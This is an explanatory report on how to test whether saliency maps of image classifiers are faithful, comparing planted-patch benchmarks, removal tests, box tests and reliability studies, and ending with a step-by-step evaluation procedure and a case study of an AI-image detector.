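Casper and colleagues ranked occlusion first of 16 methods, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ranked it eighth of ten. The two studies used different networks, images and scoring rules, and a change of scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking.

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, 10 of which form a patch. One map scores seven of the patch's pixels 1 and every other pixel 0. A second map scores one of the patch's pixels 1, the other nine 0.01, and every pixel outside the patch 0.

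| Map | Correlation with the mask | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Solid block over most of the patch | 0.82 | 85% |
| One strong pixel, nine weak ones | 0.33 | 100% |

The second map ranks every pixel correctly, and the AUROC measures only the ranking. The correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, so it is higher for evenly filled blocks. Occlusion makes such blocks, while gradient maps tend to have a few very strong pixels. This probably explains part of the disagreement, though nobody has rescored either study's maps to check.

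### Artificial scenes with a known rule

In the patch tests, a single region decides the answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests saliency maps when the answer depends on a combination of regions. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64×64-pixel images with objects in random positions. Each image has the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also have a large box, a small box or both, which gives 12 combinations.

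The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a small network on them. They then measured the network's accuracy on new images of each combination of objects. Since some combinations differ by only one object, this shows which objects the label depends on.

Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "the label is 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. One of them works like this:

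- If the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is there too, and 0 when it isn't.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A.

Suppose an image has the large box and the letter B, but no small box. The label is 0, and it would still be 0 if the letter were an A. A correct map should therefore highlight the large box and ignore the letter.

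Kim and colleagues measured the shares of a map's total score that fell on the relevant objects and on the irrelevant ones. The first measure is much like relevance mass. They counted a map as successful if the relevant objects got more than half. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and a related method called DeConvNet. Even the better methods gave less to the relevant object when an irrelevant one was also in the picture.

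Under the complex rules, the relevant share fell for every method. On average, it only just reached one half for Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference image. It fell further for Grad-CAM. With one exception, no method succeeded on all the combinations for any complex rule. For the rule above, an image with the large box and the letter B was the worst case for 13 of the 15 methods and variants, and most of them assigned more of their score to the letter than to the box.

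A user could not have worked out the rule from the maps. Even Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule.

Two larger networks showed the same decline. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, worst-case scores fell further, to well below one half for every method even under the simple rules. They suggest that SMERF scores are a rough upper bound on how well the methods would do on real photographs.

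However, some of the decline may come from the networks. Their accuracy was 100% for every combination under the simple rules but as low as 90% for some under the complex rules, so they did not always follow the rule. The check also covers only the label, not the class score. The letter might shift the score slightly without changing the label, and a faithful map would then attribute some of the score to it. This seems unlikely to explain maps that attribute most of the score to the letter.

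The images in CLEVR-XAI are closer to photographs. A network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, and the known region is the object or objects that the question is about. The test takes this region from the question, so it assumes that a network answering correctly has used the right object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The experimenter can measure how much the beak matters by drawing the same bird without one, which leaves no hole in the picture.

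### Pasted objects and grids of photographs

Yang and Kim built a test called BAM by pasting objects from some photographs onto scenes from others (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019). Each picture has two labels, such as "dog" for the object and "bedroom" for the scene. One network learns to name the object and another the scene. The dog should matter much more to the first network, so a good attribution method should score it higher for that network.

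This resembles the earlier comparison of the cow and grass classifiers. An attribution method that always outlines the animal would give both networks the same map, so it would do badly on BAM. BAM doesn't require the assumption that the dog is the only evidence, because it compares two maps of the same picture. Kim and colleagues report that their results for simple rules roughly agree with those of Yang and Kim.

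A third design stitches several photographs into a grid. If a cow is in one cell and a bus in another, a map for "cow" should highlight the cow's cell. But a classifier that processes the whole grid may also use a meadow in the bus's cell as evidence for "cow". *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) rules this out by ensuring that only one cell can influence the output. One way is to run the feature-detecting layers on each cell separately and connect the class score to a single cell. Any importance the map assigns outside that cell is then wrong, whatever the network has learned.

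This certainty has drawbacks. A map that covers the right cell evenly gets a perfect score, although it doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. Occlusion can hardly fail the test, because hiding any other cell leaves the class score exactly the same. The network also has to be rewired, so it is not quite the one people use.

### Replacing the classifier with a formula

*ShapBPT* (2026) includes a test with no trained network at all. If $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, the class score is

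$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If half of the cow's pixels are visible, the score is 0.5. Each of the cow's pixels contributes $1/|G|$ to the score, and the other pixels contribute nothing. Pixels don't interact, so there is only one reasonable map, and the formula still works when part of the image is hidden.

On 574 ImageNet photographs, the paper's attribution method did better than the one it was designed to improve on, with the same number of evaluations. The test may favour the new method, because the right answer is always the outline of an object, and the method divides the image into regions that follow its content and so fit such outlines well. The test also can't be used for class-activation methods, which need a network's layers.

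Even with planted evidence, the set of important pixels can depend on how one defines importance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses 64-pixel images that contain either a T-shaped or an L-shaped figure, each in its own fixed position. The absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L, so the region known to be important includes both positions. But a network could do the whole task using only the pixels at the T's position. A faithful map of that network would cover about half of the known region, and would score lower because it leaves out pixels the network doesn't use.

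### Comparing patch tests with removal tests

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran patch tests and removal tests on the same ten attribution methods, so the rankings can be compared. The table gives each method's average scores, in percent, for a ResNet-50 without SPADE, with its rank in brackets. For deletion, lower is better.

| Method | Patch (AUROC) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 98.03 (1) | 53.90 (2) | 10.16 (6) |
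| Guided Backprop | 95.73 (2) | 43.95 (4) | 9.48 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 94.10 (3) | 42.65 (5) | 7.78 (1) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 90.81 (4) | 46.34 (3) | 9.71 (5) |
| LIME | 90.69 (5) | 73.19 (1) | 14.69 (9) |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.61 (6) | 41.10 (6) | 8.79 (2) |
| GradientSHAP | 89.51 (7) | 40.62 (7) | 8.81 (3) |
| Occlusion | 88.29 (8) | 32.76 (9) | 11.58 (8) |
| Gradient | 87.87 (9) | 29.90 (10) | 14.95 (10) |
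| Gradient times image | 85.44 (10) | 37.36 (8) | 10.23 (7) |

If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With ten methods, the denominator is 990. The correlations below are this report's own calculation from the published averages:

| Rankings compared | Sum of $d_i^2$ | $\rho$ |
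|---|---|---|
| Patch and insertion | 32 | 0.81 |
| Patch and deletion | 92 | 0.44 |
| Insertion and deletion | 134 | 0.19 |

On these figures, insertion agrees with the patch test much better than deletion does, and the two removal tests hardly agree with each other. The clearest case is LIME, which has by far the best insertion score, the second-worst deletion score and a middling patch score. LIME marks whole regions of the image, and restoring a few of them to an empty canvas may be enough for the network to recognise the object.

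Ten methods are too few for firm conclusions. If two rankings of ten items were unrelated, a correlation of 0.65 or more in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, so only the 0.81 is larger than chance would usually produce. Removing a single method can also change the result considerably. Without LIME, the correlation between insertion and deletion rises from 0.19 to 0.48. Several of the methods are also closely related, such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, so the table contains fewer than ten independent cases.

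The tests also used different images, and only those in the patch test had patches. The network in that test had extra training on the patches. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues don't say outright whether the removal tests used the same network or the original one.

With a ResNet-50, the patch ranking of the ten methods on photographs of food and of celebrities' faces is close to the ranking on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92. The ranking changes with ConvNeXt, a newer type of network. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT falls from third place to last of the eight methods tested and LIME comes first, but on faces LIME comes last. The correlations with insertion and deletion might therefore be quite different for another network.

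The patch and removal tests can also give opposite results for the same change to a method. With a faster version of SPADE, LIME's patch score rose from 90.69% to 93.94%, but its insertion score fell from 73.19% to 65.42% and its deletion score also got worse. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had chosen how much of each layer to remove by maximising the patch score, so that score is weaker evidence for their method.

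### A patch that stands out may flatter the map

The two best methods on the patch test, Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, are the ones whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers. A method that highlights whatever is conspicuous in the picture will highlight an emoji even if its map reflects nothing about the network.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection:

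- In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
- In the second, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third, there were no watermarks.

The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 92% on images with the same pattern and 79% on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the second version had an AUROC of about 89% on both sets of images.

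Clark and colleagues then made maps of test photographs with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods. For each map, they divided the average absolute importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of network. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. When the first two kinds of network were compared, whether the watermark had been a useful clue explained only 2% to 3%.

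An edge detector gave similar results. Some methods' results even depended on how the software stored brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale so that dark pixels had high values, the networks performed as before, but GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermark less importance than the same area when the watermark was absent.

This is a serious problem for patch tests. A map would have scored nearly as well on a network trained to ignore the watermark as on one trained to use it. Clark and colleagues also cast doubt on Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about a watermark on photographs of horses, since a map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier didn't use it. However, that classifier did rely on the watermark. The deep network hardly used it, and its map highlighted the horse and rider instead. The watermark's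 conspicuousness therefore can't have been the only influence on the maps, although the two classifiers were of very different types.

The results for the third kind of network are harder to interpret. The saliency maps for these networks gave the watermark the most importance, although it was absent from the training images. That may be partly correct, because the watermark did worsen the networks' performance. Their AUROC fell from 90% on ordinary images to 87% when half of each class had the watermark, and to 85% when it was mostly on dogs.

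One safeguard is to train a second network with the same patch at the same frequency, but with the labels unchanged. The patch is then equally common and visible, but carries no information about the class. A method passes if it gives the patch much more importance for the first network than for the second. An edge detector would fail, because it would give the patch the same importance for both.

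### The network may use more than the patch

The known region is correct only if the network relies on the patch alone, and training doesn't guarantee this. Two of the patches that Casper and colleagues planted each worked only on images of one class. For example, they added a green star to photographs of wallets and labelled them "orangutan", but left the labels unchanged when they added the star to other photographs. The network therefore had to recognise the wallet as well as the star. A faithful map should highlight both, but the mask contains only the star.

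Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also used two patches planted on a single class and two planted on any image. In a larger run with 21,121 images, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 96% and 91% for the patches that could appear on any image, and 87% for each of the single-class patches. We would expect the lower scores if the network also used the wallet or the wolf on which the patch appeared. But the patches also looked different, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

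In the cow example, suppose the experimenter pastes a star over an empty patch of sky and trains the network to answer "bus". The star adds 0.50 to the class score for "bus", and the cow adds 0.30 because the training images with stars mostly showed cows. The faithful map then has a relevance mass of 63% for the star, while a map that marks only the star gets 100%. Both maps have an AUROC of 100% because both rank the star first. A score based on the ranking is therefore safer when the patch is the main but not the only evidence.

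In the main experiment of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, the patch changed the answer as intended in 73.2% of cases, so the rest of the image sometimes outweighed it. In the successful cases, the patch was necessary for the answer, but something else in the image may have helped. The evaluator can test this by pasting the patch onto many unrelated photographs. If the class score is always about the same, the rest of the image has little influence.

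### Natural evidence is less compact

A patch is small, solid and in one place, whereas the evidence for "cow" in a photograph may include the head, the hide, the grass and the fence behind it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well patch results carry over to images with dispersed evidence, so they ran removal tests too. The SMERF results suggest that patch results carry over poorly, since the same methods did worse when the answer depended on several objects.

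The size and number of the important features also affect which method does best. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion, which did best in their tests, is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. A single patch of moderate size suits it well. They add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than finding a natural flaw. A failure on a patch test should therefore count for more than a success, although Casper and colleagues are cautious even about failures because they tried so few kinds of trigger.

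Planted images can also be unfamiliar to the network, as images with missing pixels are. The risk is greatest when the experimenter pastes or stitches pictures together for a network that has seen only ordinary photographs. BAM, SMERF and the patch tests largely remove this risk by including similar pictures in training. Rao and colleagues reduce it by processing the cells separately, since each cell is an ordinary photograph. When a network is trained on planted images, however, the result applies to that specially trained network. A hospital that wants to check the maps of its existing classifier would still have to assume that the method works equally well on that classifier.

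## Choosing among the measures and reporting the result

An evaluator who can't plant evidence has to choose among the box tests and removal tests, and the choice matters because these tests often rank attribution methods differently. Insertion and deletion hardly agreed with each other in the study that used emoji patches, and studies designed to compare the measures have found the same problem on a larger scale.

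### How far the measures agree

Psychologists often use tests with no answer key, such as anxiety questionnaires, but they can still check a test's reliability, or how consistent its results are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied these checks to removal tests. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times image, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. They used an edge detector as a trivial control.

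They scored every map in three ways. Two were removal tests that replaced up to 100 pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. The third replaced one pixel at a time and correlated the drops in the class score with the map's values, much like Deletion Correlation. They then calculated three kinds of reliability:

| Question | Statistic | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Does a measure rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 to 0.48 |
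| Do different methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image? | Average rank correlation between methods | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Do different measures give similar scores to the same maps? | Rank correlation between measures | −0.22 to 0.77 |

Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the images disagree about the ranking and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result, 0.48, came from removing the highest-ranked pixels first and filling them with the average colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which this test ranked low fairly consistently, and to 0.13 when random colours replaced the average colour.

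These values are easier to interpret in the case of only two methods and many images. Alpha is then $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of images on which one method wins. An alpha of 0.65 would mean that the better method wins on about 90% of images, 0.48 about 85%, and 0.13 about 68%.

A method that wins on 68% of 10,000 images will almost certainly win more often on similar images too, but someone looking at one patient's scan can't assume that it gave the better map. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to future images, which is true for individual images but too pessimistic for averages over many images. A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is faulty, because even a perfect measure would have a low alpha if one method really worked better on some images and another on others.

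The disagreement between measures is more worrying. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times image or SHAP did best, depending on the fill. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times image did worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. Also, in maps with negative scores, the lowest-ranked pixels aren't the irrelevant ones, as Cai and colleagues pointed out.

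Even the highest correlation in the table's last row, 0.77 between the two removal orders for SHAP, reflects disagreement between the tests. A large drop in the class score is good when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first but bad when the lowest-ranked are removed first, so the positive correlation means that images with good results on one test tended to have bad results on the other. Some images probably lose their class score easily, whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

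Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results as an illustration. A broader study by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods and three trivial controls (random noise, an edge detector and a centred blob), using 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. To find redundant measures, they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They called two measures potentially redundant if tau exceeded 0.9, which allows about three disagreements among the 66 pairs.

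Only two pairs of measures came close to this standard throughout. One pair measures how concentrated a map is (0.94 to 1.0), and the other measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly (0.88 to 1.0). Neither pair measures faithfulness, and no pair among the six faithfulness measures was significantly correlated in all three combinations of network and image collection.

The choice of fill affected most of the faithfulness measures. When single pixels were deleted, the correlation between the rankings under two fills was sometimes below 0.2. Deleting square patches instead gave correlations above 0.85 between all four fills. But with the ResNet-50, patch deletion also ranked random noise highly, so a consistent ranking can still be wrong. No faithfulness measure ranked all three trivial controls low in every combination. One measure, which counts how often the class score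 rises as pixels are added, ranked the centred blob first on one collection and last on the other.

Stassin and colleagues also found that random noise did well on the random-weights check, because its map changes every time, whether or not the network does. An evaluator can detect this by making each map twice without changing the weights.

Measures can also fail when the images differ from ordinary photographs. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined ten measures and five attribution methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. They also tested whether each measure stayed steady under minor changes and reacted to disruptive ones. In one image, covering some farmland with a black rectangle raised the score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38.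 Part of the problem is that one piece of farmland can substitute for another, as one headlight of a car can for the other.

They found box tests unreliable for classes that cover a large area, which makes sense because even a uniform map scores well when the class fills most of the image. Randomisation checks were more stable, as were robustness measures, which test whether the map stays the same when the image changes slightly. But this stability doesn't justify using robustness to judge faithfulness. Because a centred blob never changes, it got top scores on two of the robustness measures used by Stassin and colleagues.

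### Faulty measures or different claims

Two measures can disagree because one is faulty or because they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason accounts for most of the differences between the standard measures. In their view, a "faithful" explanation is one that is accurate about the model's behaviour, but the word doesn't specify which claim the explanation makes. A high score for a patch could mean that the classifier needs it, that the patch is enough by itself, or that removing it would lower the class score by a certain amount.

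They prove that these claims can conflict by constructing a small model with four features. Its class score is 20 with all four present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three maps of this model:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores given to the four features | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Mean squared error in predicting the four drops (lower is better) | 0 | 25.5 | 28 |
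| Class score with only the top two features kept (higher is better) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Class score with the top two features removed (lower is better) | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Each measure ranks a different map first, and none of the rankings is wrong. Map 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing a single feature. Map 2 identifies the best pair of features to keep, and Map 3 identifies the pair whose removal does the most damage. Someone has to decide what the map is for before we can say which is most faithful, and more data would not change that.

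Shanklin and colleagues use credit decisions to show how the purpose can inform the choice. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it because the notice omits it. Splitting joint effects equally is defensible in general but unhelpful if the notice is meant to help people find errors.

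This argument doesn't justify every disagreement. When Stassin and colleagues changed only the fill, single-pixel deletion ranked the methods differently. For a doctor who asks whether the classifier used the lesion, this dependence on the fill is an error, because her question has nothing to do with black or white. For other purposes, "important compared with black" and "important compared with white" could be separate claims, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference is sometimes part of the claim. But random noise can't be good evidence for any claim a map is supposed to support, so a test that ranks noise above real methods has probably measured the damage from removing pixels.

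The edge detector's success is harder to judge. If the network ignores flat areas of sky, a map that ranks them last is right about them, even though it was made without the network. The removal test is then working correctly, but a good score doesn't show that the map came from the network's behaviour.

An evaluator can often separate the two explanations by writing down the claim and then changing only details it doesn't specify, such as the fill or patch size. If the ranking changes, the measure is unreliable for that claim. If the ranking holds but another measure disagrees, the two measures may well be testing different things. The claim has to be written down before the test, because otherwise anyone with a bad result can say afterwards that the measure tested the wrong claim.

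### A procedure for testing a map

1. State the claim the map must support. For example, "hiding the highlighted area lowers the class score more than hiding another area of the same size". This prevents the evaluator from choosing a claim to fit the results.
2. Choose the measure that tests this claim. Deletion tests whether the classifier needs the highlighted pixels, and insertion whether they are enough. Deletion Correlation tests the sizes of the scores, and a box test checks only location. This step guards against using evidence for one claim to support another, as when the brain-tumour classifier's box scores rose without a consistent improvement on the removal tests.
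3. Include trivial controls. Random noise, a centred blob and an edge detector are enough for most photographs, but medical images also need an average mask. Report each method's lead over the best control. This guards against giving a method credit for the photographer's habit of centring the subject.
4. For a removal test, use at least two fills and a random order with regions of the same shape. The diagnostics for unfamiliar images belong here too. They guard against mistaking the network's reaction to damage for a loss of evidence.
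5. Add a planted test if it is possible to train copies of the classifier, including a control copy for which the patch is uninformative. This guards against a bias that all the other tests share.
6. Report intervals over independent images, and report every disagreement between measures, fills and controls. The intervals guard against treating chance differences as real, and full reporting guards against selecting the one measure on which a favoured method wins.

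The intervals should be for paired differences, which the evaluator gets by subtracting the control's score from the method's score on each image and then averaging the results. Scores for different methods tend to rise and fall together because some images are easier than others, and subtraction cancels much of this shared variation. If two methods' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 60%, so the evaluator needs 40% as many images for the same precision.

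Two slices from one patient, or two edited versions of one photograph, are not independent, so they don't count as separate evidence. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, drawing patients at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and calculating their average difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives the interval.

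### Maps for a detector of AI-generated photographs

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure. They built a classifier to detect AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. Platforms approve refunds based on review photographs, so a platform that rejects a photograph may have to justify its decision. Kuturin and colleagues wanted to know whether a saliency map could be part of the justification.

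Before testing, they stated that hiding what a map highlights must lower the logit for "generated" more than hiding what a trivial control highlights, and that the interval for the difference must exclude zero. They tested this by replacing regions with blur, in order, on two sets of images. One set contained entirely generated pictures, and the other contained real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area.

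They also had to fix the detector, because even a faithful saliency map might otherwise have shown only traces of a file format. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files, and their best early model had learned mainly to tell the formats apart. Its average precision fell from 0.9999 on the original files to 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to WebP. Training on converted generated images didn't help much, because the detector learned to recognise traces of the conversion. It gave generated images in their original format a median probability of only 0.0004 of being generated. They finally selected a version trained on images that had all gone through the same conversion.

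On the earlier repaired detector, none of the 13 maps had a clear lead over random noise for the edited photographs, and two did for the entirely generated images. Kuturin and colleagues say that is about what chance would produce over all 26 comparisons. On the selected detector, 12 of 17 maps had a clear lead for 200 edited photographs and eight did for 60 generated images, while chance would produce only about one clear lead over the 34 comparisons. The 17 maps include a centred blob and an edge detector, neither of which had a clear lead, so all the clear leads came from the 15 real methods.

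The table gives some of the results for the selected detector, with 95% intervals in brackets. Kuturin and colleagues chose the region ensemble, a map that combines three others and fits the result to the outlines of small regions in the image.

| Map | Lead over noise, edited | Lead over noise, generated | Average precision for the edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
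| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.466 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) | 0.183 |
| Centred blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the detector. The earlier detector had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so most of the maps described an output that was always strongly negative. The intervals were also very wide (occlusion's ran from −0.57 to 0.23), so the test could easily have missed a lead like the one occlusion had on the selected detector. The earlier result is therefore inconclusive and does not show that the maps were no better than noise. Even the selected detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs.

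The comparison with noise is also slightly too easy for the edited photographs. The centred blob beat noise by an estimated 0.037, while the weakest of the 12 successful maps beat it by 0.045. That map may not be better than the blob, which is why step 3 uses the best control.

The region ensemble only matched the blob at finding the edited area, because the edits tended to be near the centre. Their average precisions were 0.466 (0.425 to 0.506) and 0.462 (0.420 to 0.504). In the pointing game, the edge detector was right 65% of the time, the blob 56% and the region ensemble 44%. Occlusion did well on the removal test but had a much lower average precision than the blob. The ensemble did a little better than the blob on small edits (0.336 versus 0.290), but there were only 58 of these and the paper gives no intervals for them.

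The marked areas are also imperfect references. They show where the editing tool was supposed to make changes, but in a typical image 17.5% of the changed pixels lay outside them. For one of the image generators, the figure was 34.5%.

Averages can also hide missing results. RISE had the largest lead over noise on the edited photographs, 0.177, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive scores, and its average precision of 0.459 is based on those five. Kuturin and colleagues therefore report a second set of figures that counts every photograph the detector failed to flag as zero. This set describes what a user of the whole system would get, while the first describes the maps. With the zeros included, the ensemble's average precision falls to 0.200 and the blob's to 0.175.

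The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because the comparison resampled images rather than scenes. The full collection has 368 edited images but only 217 different scenes. In another experiment, resampling scenes instead of images made the intervals 5% to 64% wider.

The main gap in the evidence is that Kuturin and colleagues tested the selected detector with only one fill, blur, which favours occlusion because occlusion also uses blur. On the earlier detector, they also tried the average colour. One region-based method's lead over noise went from −0.755 with blur to 2.359 with the average colour, and the other region-based methods' leads also changed sign. However, the intervals for all these leads included zero. With the average colour, the first method beat noise on only 53 of 120 images, so a few extreme images produced most of its apparent lead. These results are weak evidence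 that the fill changes the ranking, but there is no evidence that the ranking on the selected detector would hold with a different fill.

Inpainting would be a bad choice here because a generated fill could add the traces the detector looks for. For an edited photograph, the evaluator could instead restore the original pixels, which removes the edit and leaves an ordinary picture.

Kuturin and colleagues recommend the ensemble for locating edits and don't claim that it explains the detector's decisions. Their caution is reasonable, since they used only one fill for the removed pixels and ran no planted test. But the evidence that the ensemble locates edits is even weaker, because a blob in the middle of the image did about as well overall. They also didn't test whether the map helps a moderator make better decisions.

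### Matching the measure to the use

A moderator has to justify one decision at a time, and an average over many images gives little evidence about a single map, so it's better to test the image in question. The evaluator can hide the highlighted region, then hide 199 random regions of the same size and shape, one at a time, and compare the drops in the class score. If no more than nine of the random regions cause as large a drop, the highlighted region is in the top 5%. The result should also hold when the hidden pixels are filled in a different way.

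| Use of the map | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spurious cues | Add and remove the suspected cue and record the class score; use a planted cue to test the method | The map may highlight a conspicuous cue that the classifier ignores |
| Locating an object | Average precision or IoU against outlines, compared with a centred blob or average mask | People may take good location as evidence of what the classifier used |
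| Comparing methods | Deletion and insertion with at least two fills, plus a planted test | The ranking may hold only for that fill or classifier |
| Justifying one decision | Deletion on that image, compared with random regions of the same shape | The classifier may be reacting to the altered image instead of the lost evidence |
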